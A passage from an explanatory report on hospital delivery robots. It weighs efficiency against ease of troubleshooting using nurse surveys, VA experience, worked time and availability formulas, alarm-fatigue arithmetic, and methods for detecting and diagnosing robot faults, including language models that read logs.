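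A third paper, *How Robots Help Nurses Focus on Professional Task Engagement* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), also reports a survey of 331 nurses in the same months, at a large Taiwanese hospital. Nurses who said the robots let them concentrate on professional work were more satisfied with their jobs and more likely to think their health had improved. Both were associated with less intention to leave nursing.

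The 2021 and 2023 papers almost certainly describe the same nurses. The 2025 paper very likely does too. Its abstract gives no survey dates, but the number of nurses, their workplace, the robots' job and the two-wave design all match, and all three papers have authors at Chang Gung University. It is therefore safer to count the three papers as evidence from one group of nurses at one hospital than to treat the 2025 result as independent confirmation of the 2023 result. If the sample is the same, the nurses gave their answers more than five years before the *Decision Support Systems* paper came out.

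The 2023 paper explains why these nurses might have liked their robots. A single robot made more than 200 trips a day between the storeroom and 60 operating rooms, averaging 200 metres each, so it hauled heavy equipment about 40 kilometres a day.

### What the coefficients support

*Enhancing Nurse–Robot Engagement* is useful because it reports the numbers behind its conclusion. Nurses rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "Robot benefits" covered the time and effort the robots saved them. "Robot maintenance" covered the time and effort the robots took from other tasks, which is close to troubleshooting effort. The main outcome was engagement, defined as nurses' intention to use the robots and help keep them running. The researchers also measured nurses' attitude (their overall opinion of the robots) and how much they liked trying new technology.

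They then fitted a model that estimates each link while holding the others constant. Its coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. The coefficient for benefits on engagement was .13, so a nurse one standard deviation above average on perceived benefits scored .13 of a standard deviation higher on engagement, or about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The coefficient for maintenance was −.15, a slightly stronger link in the opposite direction. Both were statistically significant.

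The direct effects of benefits and maintenance are about the same size, and the paper reports no test of the difference between them. Yet the researchers concluded that benefits had a greater impact on engagement.

The conclusion that benefits matter more than maintenance for nurses' engagement with the robots depends on counting the indirect effect through attitude. Nurses who saw more benefits had a much better opinion of the robots (a correlation of .66), and those with a better opinion were more willing to engage with them (.52). Maintenance had no measurable effect on attitude (a coefficient of −.00). The simple correlations with engagement also support the conclusion, at .43 for benefits and −.11 for maintenance.

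The evidence for the indirect route is weaker than it looks, however. When the researchers checked which questions the nurses answered in similar ways, the three questions about attitude overlapped considerably with those about benefits (loadings of .41 to .45 on the benefits factor). Nurses who agree that the robot saves them time and nurses who agree that it is a good thing may be expressing much the same view, so some of the strong link between benefits and attitude probably arises because the two sets of questions partly measure the same opinion.

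The researchers attribute the −.00 to the hospital's own robot maintenance team, which spared nurses this work and so gave them little reason to think badly of the robots. Nurses' average score for maintenance was 3.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale, which is consistent with having no strong view. Their answers varied a good deal, though, so some nurses must have felt a burden. The hospital was therefore already handling much of the troubleshooting when the nurses were asked how much it mattered. The researchers suggest that their findings may extend to hospitals with similar features, and they mention the maintenance team in that context. The 2025 abstract does not include this limit.

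The paper also reports a correlation of −.06 between perceived benefits and perceived maintenance, which means the two shared less than half a per cent of their variation. Nurses who found the robots more helpful did not tend to find them more or less trouble to maintain. This does not rule out a conflict between efficiency and easy troubleshooting, because all the nurses were rating the same hospital's robots, and a trade-off between designs can only show up when someone compares different designs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine robot features. If the 2025 recommendation came from the same survey, it is also limited by the lack of a comparison between designs.

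Other evidence suggests that robot upkeep can burden nurses and affect care. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a systematic review of ways to keep hospital staff, summarises a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues in which nurses who put more effort into keeping robots running reported more time pressure (a coefficient of .16) and more missed care (.13), meaning nursing that patients needed and did not get. Missed care is more serious than a low opinion of a robot. In hospitals generally, it is associated with longer stays and higher mortality, as *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* notes. However, nobody has traced the full sequence from a stuck robot to a patient's death, and the association in Huang's study may arise because overworked nurses both miss more care and find robots more of a burden.

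### Robots that nobody could repair

The US Veterans Health Administration has had a very different experience from the hospital in Taiwan. Beth Ripley, the acting head of its innovation office, told a conference in November 2026 that robots can stand unused in rural hospitals because "there's no one to come and fix them". According to Health Data Management's *VA innovation chief says rural hospitals need robots* (2026), she urged developers to design for the skills of existing staff, such as the biomedical engineers who maintain scanners.

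A robot that could save five minutes per trip saves no time while it is out of service waiting for a technician. A hospital that faces such waits gains very little from extra functions until someone can keep the robot running.

Ripley had said in March that 65 of the 90 facilities that replied to a department survey were using robots, with 121 uses in all, 37 of them for delivery. Staff then visited some of the sites and found some robots working well. However, Nextgov's *VA's early uses of robots have shown mixed success, but excitement remains* (2026) reports that Ripley said many were "sitting in closets" or dead in a hallway. In one case, her colleagues followed a robot for 96 minutes on an errand that would have taken three minutes on foot.

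Ripley named the department's Houston hospital as its most successful site. The building was designed with robots in mind, and the hospital had trained its own staff to look after them so that it did not depend on the manufacturers for repairs. It is impossible to say whether the building's design or the staff training helped more, but Houston got its good results without having to choose between efficiency and easy repair.

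These remarks were made at conferences and include no count of idle robots or breakdown of why they were idle. Some of the robots in closets may have worked well but been of no use to anyone. Ripley wants the department to use more robots, though, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate their failures.

Her account is also a reason to be careful with opinion surveys. She said clinicians' feedback about robots was "overwhelmingly positive" in the same network where robots were standing in closets. People can like the idea of a robot, or remember when it worked, without having one that delivers anything. *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, an interview study, reports similar hopes among ward nurses, who expected robots to spare their backs and save their "brain power for more critical things". These are good reasons to want robots that save effort, but they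 are expectations, and such nurses don't yet know how much work troubleshooting will take.

### Counting the minutes

A hospital can get further by putting both sides into the same unit. Let N be the number of trips a day, s the staff minutes that each trip saves, p the probability that a trip includes a stoppage, and r the staff minutes that each stoppage takes. Then:

**Net minutes saved per day = N(s − pr)**

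The term pr is the average staff time spent troubleshooting per trip, including trips without a stoppage. If a tenth of trips include a stoppage and each stoppage takes 20 minutes of staff time, the average is two minutes per trip.

A hypothetical hospital makes 200 robot trips a day and can choose between a fast design and a simpler one. The fast design saves five minutes per trip, but it stops on 10% of trips, and each stop takes 20 minutes of staff time to fix. The simpler design saves four minutes per trip, stops on 5% of trips, and takes eight minutes of staff time to fix per stop. The last row of the table shows the fast design if each stop also took eight minutes to fix.

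| Design | Minutes saved per trip (s) | Stoppage probability (p) | Staff minutes per stoppage (r) | Stoppages per day | Minutes spent on stoppages | Net minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0.10 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 600 |
| Simpler | 4 | 0.05 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 720 |
| Fast, with quicker fixes | 5 | 0.10 | 8 | 20 | 160 | 840 |

The simpler robot saves two hours of staff time a day compared with the original fast one. It loses one minute per trip but saves an average of 1.6 minutes of troubleshooting. The fast design would match it if stoppages took 14 minutes to fix instead of 20, or if they occurred on 7% of trips instead of 10%. With eight-minute fixes, the fast design would be the best of the three, so the hospital might do better to ask its vendor for easier repairs than to buy the simpler robot.

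By the formula, the Taiwanese researchers' advice would be right if stoppages were rare enough. Saving another minute on every trip saves N minutes a day, while shortening every stoppage by a minute saves only Np. At a stoppage probability of 10%, a minute saved per trip therefore saves as much time as taking ten minutes off each repair, and at 1%, as much as taking off a hundred. As robots become more reliable, ease of troubleshooting affects the total less, until it is almost irrelevant. If both robots in the example stopped a tenth as often, the fast one would save 960 minutes a day and the simpler one 792.

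The result also depends on whose minutes r includes. Suppose a maintenance team deals with every stoppage of the fast robot. Nurses then save the full 1,000 minutes a day, and the team spends 400. With the simpler robot, nurses would save 800 minutes and the team would spend 80. The nurses would reasonably prefer the fast robot, even though the hospital as a whole would save 120 fewer minutes a day with it. A split like this could explain the survey results from Taiwan. The fast robot might also be a sensible choice for a hospital that can hire technicians but cannot find nurses.

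The saving s has to be staff time, so the 96-minute errand would save up to three minutes if nobody had gone along, and lose 93 if somebody had to. Time spent loading and unloading is subtracted from s. If a porter has to finish the delivery on foot after a stoppage, the walking time counts towards r. A hospital has to measure p and r under its own conditions, in a trial if possible.

### Time out of service

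Net minutes can look respectable for a robot that is hardly ever there. If a robot breaks down and nobody touches it for a week, it takes up no troubleshooting time at all. Engineers use a second measure, availability, for the share of time that a machine is fit for use:

**Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)**

Mean time between failures (MTBF) here means the average time the robot works before it fails. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the robot is back in service. For a hospital, MTTR has to include waiting for someone to notice the failure, for a technician to arrive and for parts, although some vendors count only the hands-on work.

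A robot that runs for 40 hours between failures and takes two hours to repair is available 40/42 of the time, or 95.2%. If the manufacturer doubles the time between failures to 80 hours, availability rises to 80/82, or 97.6%. If the hospital halves the repair time to one hour, availability also rises to 97.6% (40/41). The two changes always have the same effect because availability depends only on the ratio between the two times. A hospital can rarely rebuild a robot to fail half as often, but it may well be able to halve the repair time by training a few people and keeping spare parts on hand.

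For a rural hospital, waiting for a technician can reduce a robot's availability far more than the repair itself. Suppose the same robot fails after 40 hours and a technician takes three days to arrive. Its availability is then 40/112, or about 36%. To get back to 95.2% with a three-day wait, the robot would have to run for 1,440 hours between failures, which is two months of continuous work. If no technician ever comes, even a very reliable robot stays out of service after its first failure.

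The 40 hours in this example and the fast robot's 10% stoppage rate measure different problems. A robot that makes 200 trips in 24 hours and stops on a tenth of them stops every 72 minutes on average. Blocked corridors and missed lifts would cause most of these stops, and someone on the ward can deal with them. A hospital should count them separately from breakdowns that need a repair, because a robot that rarely breaks down can still interrupt staff all day.

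### What the averages hide

Two robots with the same availability can be very different to work with. One that fails every 40 hours and takes an hour to fix is available as much of the time as one that fails every 80 hours and takes two, but it fails about 18 times in a month of continuous use instead of nine. Nurses who have to break off other work at each failure may prefer the second robot, while anyone waiting for a blood result may prefer the first because it is repaired sooner.

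The formula can also understate the effect of an interruption, because it counts only the time a nurse spends at the robot. A nurse who leaves a medicine round to free a robot also has to find her place again when she comes back. The formula can overstate the value of small savings. Four minutes saved on each of 200 trips add up to over 13 hours, but some of that time will come in pieces too short for a nurse to do much with, while a 20-minute stoppage takes 20 continuous minutes from one person's shift.

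That person is often not the one who gained. A delivery robot may save a porter or a pharmacy technician the walk and then stop outside a ward whose nurses had nothing to do with the delivery. The hospital can save time overall while a ward next to a lift that gives the robot trouble loses time. Averages across staff can hide similar differences. Seven in ten nurses in the 2023 paper had at least five years' experience, and its survey excluded students and interns. If troubleshooting bothers inexperienced nurses more, as the 2025 study suggests, a hospital that relies on new starters should expect more annoyance than the 2023 survey found.

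The total also counts urgent and routine deliveries alike, so a late blood sample adds the same number of minutes to r as a late box of gloves. A nurse has good reason to treat the late sample as worse when a doctor is waiting for the result, and time saved on linen deliveries cannot make up for a sample that has become useless. Suppose that one trip in 20 in the hypothetical hospital carries something urgent and that urgent trips stop as often as the rest. The fast robot would delay one urgent delivery every day, and the simpler one would delay one every two days.

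### When each priority is right

On staff time alone, the more efficient robot is the better choice if it saves more extra minutes per trip than it adds in troubleshooting. That is most likely where stoppages are rare, loads are heavy, deliveries can wait, and a team is on duty whenever the robot runs. The operating rooms in Taiwan seem to have met at least two of these conditions, with heavy loads and a maintenance team on duty. A hospital like that can reasonably pay for more speed or functions, as long as it counts the team's time as a cost.

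Ease of troubleshooting should come first where nurses clear stoppages themselves, where many staff are new or temporary, where the robot carries samples and medicines that patients need quickly, or where the nearest technician is hours away. The hospitals Ripley described are in the last of these situations. For them, before comparing efficiency, I would require that someone on site be able to return the robot to service, or at least unload it, at any hour it works.

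A pilot can mislead a hospital about which group it belongs to. Ripley warned that the conditions that made a robot work at one site may be missing at the next. Vendors often send engineers with a new robot, as Diligent did at MultiCare, and while the engineers are there, r is low for the nurses and repairs are quick. The hospital learns how much work troubleshooting takes only after the engineers leave.

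## Detecting a fault and finding its cause

A nurse can fix a stoppage faster if the robot has already identified the cause. The robot's software must monitor its signals, detect abnormal behaviour, list the faults that could explain it and choose a test to distinguish between them. It must then identify a cause or report that it could not find one. Many robots only detect that something is wrong. HOSBOT's steady blue light, for example, indicates a system error without identifying which one.

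### Signals, thresholds and timeouts

A delivery robot constantly measures its wheel speed, motor current, battery voltage and network signal, and how well its laser readings fit the map. The simplest way to detect a fault is to set a limit for one of these measurements. If the fit to the map drops below its limit, for example, the software reports that the robot may have lost its position.

Engineers can write a threshold check in a few lines, and anyone can understand why it raised an alarm. But a reading can cross the limit when nothing is wrong, as when someone walks in front of the robot's scanner. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (Halba, Cooper and Bellingham, 2026) describes a simulated underwater robot whose software filters its readings through a deadband, a persistence rule and a verification stage. In general, a deadband ignores small deviations, a persistence rule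 ignores brief ones, and verification repeats the check before raising the alarm. Each stage prevents some false alarms but delays the true ones.

A timeout limits how long the robot waits. For example, if the robot requests a lift and none arrives within two minutes, the software reports a failure. Timeouts catch anything that keeps the robot from finishing, including faults nobody foresaw, but they are slow and do not indicate the cause. The limit is also hard to choose. Suppose the lift usually comes within 40 seconds but takes three minutes when the meal trolleys are moving. A one-minute limit would report a false failure every lunchtime. A five-minute limit would avoid this, but if the lift controller failed, a blood sample would sit in the corridor for five minutes before the software reported a failure.

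Both checks depend on accurate measurements. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) analysed 18 failed runs by a language model that steered through simulated buildings by following written directions. After each step, the software confirmed the requested movement whether or not it had happened. The model could detect a blockage only by comparing successive camera images, and the paper counts the missing motion signal as one of two main causes of the failures. A delivery robot with the same flaw would record a normal journey even if it was stuck against a bed.

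Some faults show up only in how signals relate to each other. The method in *Data-Driven Robot Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Generative Models* (2023) learns from normal operation how pairs of measurements vary together, so it doesn't need examples of faults. On a straight corridor, for example, the left and right wheel motors should draw similar currents, and a growing gap suggests a fault even if both currents are within their limits. But relationships learned on a smooth floor may not hold on an uneven one, so a robot that crosses ramps or carpet may need a separate model for each surface.

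A person can also monitor the signals remotely. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) combines component monitoring and a data recorder with a display that lets remote operators see a robot's state and run tests on it.

### Detectors that learn from successful runs

Most delivery robots follow maps and routes that engineers can inspect. Some newer robots with arms use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These networks may have no explicit plan to compare with what happened, so researchers look for signs of faults in their internal values and output.

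*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses one sign of each kind. The first is how far the network's internal values are from those it produced on its training data, allowing for how much the values normally vary. The second is whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The network plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. The overlapping parts mostly agree in a successful run but often diverge in a failing one. An alarm goes off if either measure passes its limit.

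The team tested this detector on six real tasks and in simulation, with two different networks. On the real tasks, it scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on a scale that combines how many alarms are true with how many failures the detector catches, where 1 is perfect. It added at most three milliseconds to each decision.

However, the detector can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores an instruction, because nothing in its values or plans looks unusual. For example, it could miss a robot standing still in the wrong corridor. A timeout would eventually catch this failure, and Seligmann and colleagues use the timeout as their baseline. They count every missed failure as detected when the task's time runs out, and score a detector on how much earlier it reacts. They also warn that robots working around people cannot rely on it alone for safety.

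Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, estimate from the network's internal values how much of the task remains, and compare the estimate with how much should remain by then:

**Lag = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/T)**

Here t is the time since the start and T is the average length of a successful run. Thirty seconds into a task that usually takes a minute, half of the task should remain. If the estimated fraction remaining is 0.8, the lag is 0.3. The alarm goes off if the lag exceeds the limit.

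The researchers trained this detector on successful runs only and tested it on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 64% of the failures by the end of the run, but only 19% by the halfway point and none in the first quarter. Two detectors trained on both successful and failed runs caught 72% and 77% by the end, and one of them caught 11% in the first quarter. A robot can therefore be well into a failed task before any of these detectors raises an alarm.

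With a real arm, the results depended heavily on the task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the progress detector scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Yet when the researchers trained it only on other tasks, it scored 0.84 for pouring. Each task had only 20 attempts, so neither pouring score is reliable.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can also judge an attempt from video alone. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 recorded attempts, taken from 14 public sources, had succeeded. They averaged each model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Every general model except the smallest did better than the models trained specifically to detect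 robot failures.

When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to judge that the robot had succeeded. They did well when they could judge the result by which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depended on whether parts had fitted together. Checking a hospital robot's work would involve similar judgements, such as whether a sample tube is fully in its rack or a latch has closed. Cropping the picture to the relevant part raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points. All the recordings show robot arms at tables, so the results may not apply to a robot driving along a corridor, and newer general models may do better.

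### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a hospital's robots make 200 trips a day and a fault develops on four of those trips (2%). A detector that catches 95% of faulty trips (its sensitivity) and also goes off on 5% of normal ones (its false-alarm rate) would raise about four correct alarms and ten false ones a day.

**Share of alarms that are true = (0.95 × 4) / (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 196) = 3.8 / 13.6 ≈ 28%**

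Staff would get nearly 14 alarms a day, about ten of them false. Research tests tend to hide this problem because they include so many failures. Half the runs failed in the simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues, so a detector that caught 64% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate would be right in about 93% of its alarms. With the same rates, only 21% of alarms would be true for a hospital robot that failed on 2% of its trips.

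If a nurse needs three minutes to check each alarm, the false ones take half an hour a day. A bigger problem is that staff who keep finding nothing wrong answer more slowly, silence the device or assume that the next alarm is false as well. This is called alarm fatigue, and a robot adds to it on wards where monitors and pumps already sound all day. If nurses ignored half of the robot's alarms, with no way to tell which were true, they would respond to only about 48% of the faults, even though the detector caught 95%.

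Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are true from 28% to 66%. Making the detector sensitive enough to catch every fault would raise it only to 29%.

Requiring a second check before alerting anyone is one way to reduce false alarms. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the two together catch 90% of faults and produce one false alarm every two days, so 88% of alarms are true. Independent errors are hard to achieve, though, because two checks that use the same dirty scanner will often be wrong together.

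Hospitals should also ask vendors whether a false-alarm rate applies to each trip or to each reading. A check that runs once a second takes 180 readings during a three-minute trip. If each reading has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a false alarm and the errors are independent, about one normal trip in six will set off the check.

### Fault trees and model-based diagnosis

After detecting a failure, the robot needs a list of possible causes. A fault tree starts with the failure at the top and branches down into causes. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, while under an AND gate all of them must occur together. "Robot does not enter the lift" might branch through an OR gate into a lift controller that does not respond, a blocked doorway and a wrong position estimate. Losing contact with the remote operator might need an AND gate, because the Wi-Fi and the mobile backup both have to fail.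 If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) uses fault trees to investigate incidents with driverless trucks, treating every path from the top of the tree to the bottom as a candidate cause. An engineer can check a fault tree on paper, and a hospital can work through it by hand if the software is unavailable. But a fault tree contains only the causes its designers thought of, each kind of failure needs its own tree, and somebody has to revise the trees when the hospital replaces a lift.

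Model-based diagnosis infers causes from descriptions of how each component should behave. The software predicts what would happen if every component worked. When observations contradict the prediction, it looks for sets of faulty components that would explain them. For example, if the robot has requested a lift and received no reply, the fault may be in the robot's radio, the network or the lift controller. If the robot is still exchanging messages with its fleet server, the radio and most of the network must be working, which leaves the lift controller or its connection to the network.

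The software can use the same descriptions to diagnose many different failures, including combinations that nobody drew a fault tree for, and it needs no record of past failures. But writing the descriptions and keeping them correct takes work, and in a hospital they have to cover lifts and doors that belong to other companies.

### Diagnosis as a planning problem

*Using Platform Models for a Guided Explanatory Diagnosis Generation for Mobile Robots* (Habering, Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2021) describes a model-based method for diagnosing a fault and attempting a repair. The method starts when the robot observes something that contradicts its record of events, such as an empty conveyor belt where it has just put an object.

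Engineers first describe each component as a state machine, which lists the component's possible states and the events that move it between them. In one example, the navigation unit starts ready. It gets stuck with probability 0.25, and the robot can free it by backing up. It breaks with probability 0.1, and the robot cannot repair it. The localisation unit, which estimates the robot's position, gets lost with probability 0.05 and recovers when the robot re-estimates its position.

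The engineers then write fault variants of the robot's actions. The normal "move" action requires a working navigation unit and a known position, and changes the robot's location. The "stuck" variant requires a stuck navigation unit and changes nothing. Earlier methods let such variants occur at random, but real faults tend to persist. If a miscalibrated gripper has dropped one object, it will probably drop the next, so trying again is pointless until the robot recalibrates the gripper.

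The model also has to include actions that fail but appear to succeed. Without a suitable sensor, a robot can make the movements for putting down an object it is not holding, and it will record success. Similarly, a delivery robot that failed to lift its cart could arrive at the laboratory on time without it.

The software next turns the diagnosis into a planning problem. A planner normally searches for actions that lead from the present situation to a goal, but here it searches for events that lead from the situation before the trouble to what the robot has now observed. It has to include every action that the robot carried out, in order, but it can replace any of them with a fault variant and insert events such as getting stuck. Each solution is a possible account of what went wrong. The planner ranks solutions by their number of fault events, fewest first, and returns a set number of them.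 The software then discards any that would leave the robot in the same state as another.

To choose between the remaining candidates, the robot takes a measurement. Each candidate's probability comes from multiplying the probabilities of its fault events. A yes-or-no test divides the candidates into those that predict a yes, with a combined probability p, and those that predict a no. The robot picks the test with the highest entropy:

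**E = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)**

Entropy measures, in bits, how informative the result is likely to be. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the test splits the candidates' total probability in half, and zero when every candidate predicts the same result. The robot takes the measurement, rules out the candidates that the result contradicts, and repeats this until one candidate is left or no useful tests remain. It then tries to repair or reset the faulty component. If it cannot, it disables itself and asks a person for help.

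Habering and colleagues tested the method in simulated games of the RoboCup Logistics League, in which teams of three robots operate machines to make products and score points for delivering them. The simulator made grippers and cameras fail at random. The researchers compared their method against doing no diagnosis and against diagnosis that used fault variants but no component models.

| Chance of a fault per second | Failed plans: no diagnosis | Failed plans: without component models | Failed plans: with component models | Mean score: no diagnosis | Mean score: without component models | Mean score: with component models |
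|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 28.1% | 25.3% | 5.5% | 71.3 | 76.7 | 160.9 |
| 0.19% | 40.6% | 24.1% | 3.6% | 58.0 | 68.4 | 156.6 |
| 0.27% | 37.5% | 40.4% | 10.1% | 32.8 | 37.9 | 109.5 |

The component models accounted for most of the improvement, and a diagnosis with them took only about four seconds. Without them, the robot could determine that it had dropped an object but not that its gripper needed recalibrating, so it could not identify what to repair.

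The gains would probably be smaller in a hospital. The simulated faults were of kinds the engineers had already modelled, and the method assumes that test readings are always right. The paper reports the numbers of plans, repairs and points, but not how often the diagnosis was correct. Some of the improvement also came from broken robots withdrawing, which kept them out of their teammates' way, but a robot that disables itself in a hospital corridor gives a nurse another stoppage to deal with.

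### Testing the causes at the lift

Real readings are sometimes wrong, and Bayes' rule allows for this. Each possible fault starts with a prior, which is its probability before the test. The rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of getting that reading if the fault were the cause, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

**P(fault | reading) = P(reading | fault) × P(fault) / P(reading)**

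The robot standing outside the lift with a blood sample might assign prior probabilities of 0.5 to the lift controller being silent, 0.3 to something blocking the doorway, and 0.2 to the robot having the wrong position on its map. It scans the doorway and finds it clear, then queries the lift controller and gets a reply. The priors and the likelihoods in the table are illustrative. For example, the table assumes that the sensors miss a real obstruction one time in ten.

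| Possible fault | Prior | Likelihood of a clear reading | Probability after the clear reading | Likelihood of a reply | Probability after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift controller silent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Doorway blocked | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Robot misplaced on its map | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

For the clear reading, the prior times the likelihood gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.14, which add up to 0.62. Dividing each by 0.62 gives the fourth column, and the same steps with the second reading give the last. (Rounding keeps the columns from adding up to exactly 1.)

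After the doorway scan, the lift controller looked like the cause, and someone might reasonably have phoned the lift company. The controller's reply then made a wrong position the most likely cause, although it had started as the least likely. If the controller had not replied, the probability that a silent controller was the cause would have risen to 98%.

The robot could have saved time by querying the controller first. If both tests were perfect, the query would provide 1 bit of information, because it splits the probability in half, and the scan would provide 0.88 bits. Allowing for wrong readings, the query provides 0.71 bits on average and the scan 0.41. The time and effort each test takes also matter. The scanner is running anyway, while asking a nurse to look behind the robot takes a minute of her time. The order of the tests does not affect the final probabilities, provided that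 an error in one reading does not make an error in the other more likely.

Whether a 72% probability is enough to act on depends on the remedy. Re-estimating the position takes little time and does little harm if the position was already right, so the robot can try it. Sending for a lift engineer on the 73% probability after the first scan would waste the visit more than a quarter of the time. If no remedy is quick and low-risk enough to try, the robot should report the remaining causes and how likely each one is.

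The priors should come from the hospital's own records, because a hospital with old lifts will have more silent controllers than one with new lifts. If the priors were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the same two readings would still make a wrong position the most likely cause, but with a probability of 59%.

### Faults nobody listed, and several at once

The calculation assumes that one of the three listed faults is the cause. Suppose instead that a porter is holding the lift on another floor. The doorway is clear, the controller replies and the robot's position is correct, yet the formula still gives a 72% probability of a wrong position, because the three probabilities have to add up to 1.

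Adding "something else" to the list of possible causes helps. Suppose it has a prior of 5%, with the other priors scaled down, and that such a fault would leave a 0.9 probability of a clear doorway and a 0.95 probability of a reply from the controller, both of which were observed in the porter's case. After both readings, the probability of "something else" rises to 20%, and that of a wrong position is only 58%. The exact figures are guesswork, since nobody can know how an unknown fault will behave. But if the probability of "something else" keeps rising, the robot should stop trying to diagnose the fault and call a person.

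Hospitals can also extend the list from experience. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), researchers had a vision-language model explain recorded failures and then grouped similar explanations into categories. They first tried this on kitchen robots, whose failures experts had already sorted into eight kinds. Models fine-tuned on failures did worse than general models in unfamiliar settings and sometimes invented explanations. Someone should therefore check a new category against the recordings before adding it to the list.

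Faults are harder to diagnose when several occur at once. If a trolley is blocking the lift and the robot has also lost its position, moving the trolley will not get the robot moving again, and whoever moved it may conclude that the trolley was never a problem. The software should therefore repeat the diagnosis after each fix and keep the fixed fault in its record.

Habering and colleagues prefer the explanation with the fewest faults. This is usually sensible, but it can mislead when some faults are common. For example, two independent faults with a probability of 0.25 each occur together with a probability of about 0.06, which is more likely than a single fault with a probability of 0.05.

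Their method also treats faults as independent, but many faults in a hospital are not. Suppose the lift link and the connection to the fleet server each fail on 2% of trips. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one trip in 2,500. If half of each kind of failure came from the same faulty Wi-Fi access point, both would fail on at least one trip in 100. Software that assumed independence would treat the double failure as a rare coincidence and overlook the access point.

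### Language models that read the logs

Language models can suggest causes that nobody has listed, because they draw on general knowledge as well as the robot's records. Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, turned a robot's images, sounds and internal states into a written summary and asked a language model why the task had failed. Scheltinga and Pek (2024), in *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained models further on navigation failures because the models' explanations varied in quality. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes an assistant that diagnoses errors for users of ROS (the Robot Operating System), a widely used set of robot software. Like any language model, the assistant can give wrong answers.

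Naming the cause is often harder for these models than noticing the failure. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a test on robots in chemistry laboratories, four openly available models detected failures with an accuracy of 47 to 60% but categorised them correctly only 31 to 42% of the time. They identified when the failure happened in no more than 14% of cases.

Stronger language models were better at finding the cause of a fault in a study by Halba and colleagues. The study simulated an underwater robot in which a weight had shifted forward, and gave four models its sensor readings in 480 trials. GPT-5.5 listed the true cause among its top three in 85 to 90% of trials. It ranked the cause first in 70 to 75% of trials when the prompt contained a fair amount of engineering guidance, and in 43% when it contained little. Weaker models often kept naming the elevator, the fin that tilts the robot up or down,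 as the cause, even though the readings showed the fin following its commands. The trials covered only one kind of fault, so the figures may not apply to others.

A robot that has lost its network connection cannot reach a model like GPT-5.5. Of the three models that could run on a local computer, the best had the correct cause among its top three candidates in 60 to 78% of trials, but ranked it first in only 20 to 30%. It typically took about four minutes to answer, which is longer than many deliveries take.

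The most realistic test used 12 real incidents with Volvo's driverless trucks. For each incident, Seegers and colleagues had gigabytes of data from the truck and a person's short report, which often gave a rough time and sometimes a suspected cause. They used software to reduce the data to a timeline of the incident. Several language-model agents then analysed the timeline separately, using different methods, and causes that more than one agent found ranked higher.

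The system had the faulty file among its top three answers in 10 of the 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent using the same model, but it cost about $8.70 per incident instead of $0.94. Two engineers who knew the actual fixes judged whether any of the top three explanations was right. One accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in only four, so the success rate depends heavily on the judge. With only 12 incidents, the advantage over the single agent could be due to chance.

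The suspected causes in the reports were sometimes essential to the diagnosis but could also mislead it. In one incident, the reporter blamed the truck's speed control. The single agent followed that theory and missed the real fault, which was in detecting ground the truck could not drive on. In another, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory found an explanation that both engineers rated as fully correct. Seegers and colleagues therefore give the theory to one agent and keep it from the rest. A hospital could do the same with a nurse's note that "it's the lift again", which may be wrong this time but reflects weeks of watching the robot.

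Written logs can also leave out important details. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, the researchers first diagnosed the 18 failures from text alone and then checked each diagnosis against the images. They changed the category of two diagnoses, refined the details of the other 16, and rejected none.

Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the right response. Halba and colleagues also asked the models whether the underwater robot should continue or abort its mission. When the weight had shifted too far for the robot to control its depth, GPT-5.5 correctly chose to abort every time when the robot was cruising, but only 33% of the time when it was descending. Halba and colleagues recommend that the robot's ordinary control software put it in a safe state while a language model works on the problem, and that fixed rules check any critical decision before the robot acts on it.

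## Writing a failure explanation that leads to the right fix

Once a robot has identified a likely cause for its stoppage, it has to describe that cause in words that let a bystander choose a remedy. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) gives "localization mismatch with odometry" as an example of a message for engineers. "I am lost" would be more useful to the nurse at the lift. The message also has to name the actual cause, which is harder than finding plain words, because a clear explanation of the wrong cause leads her to fix the wrong thing.

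### What people need to know

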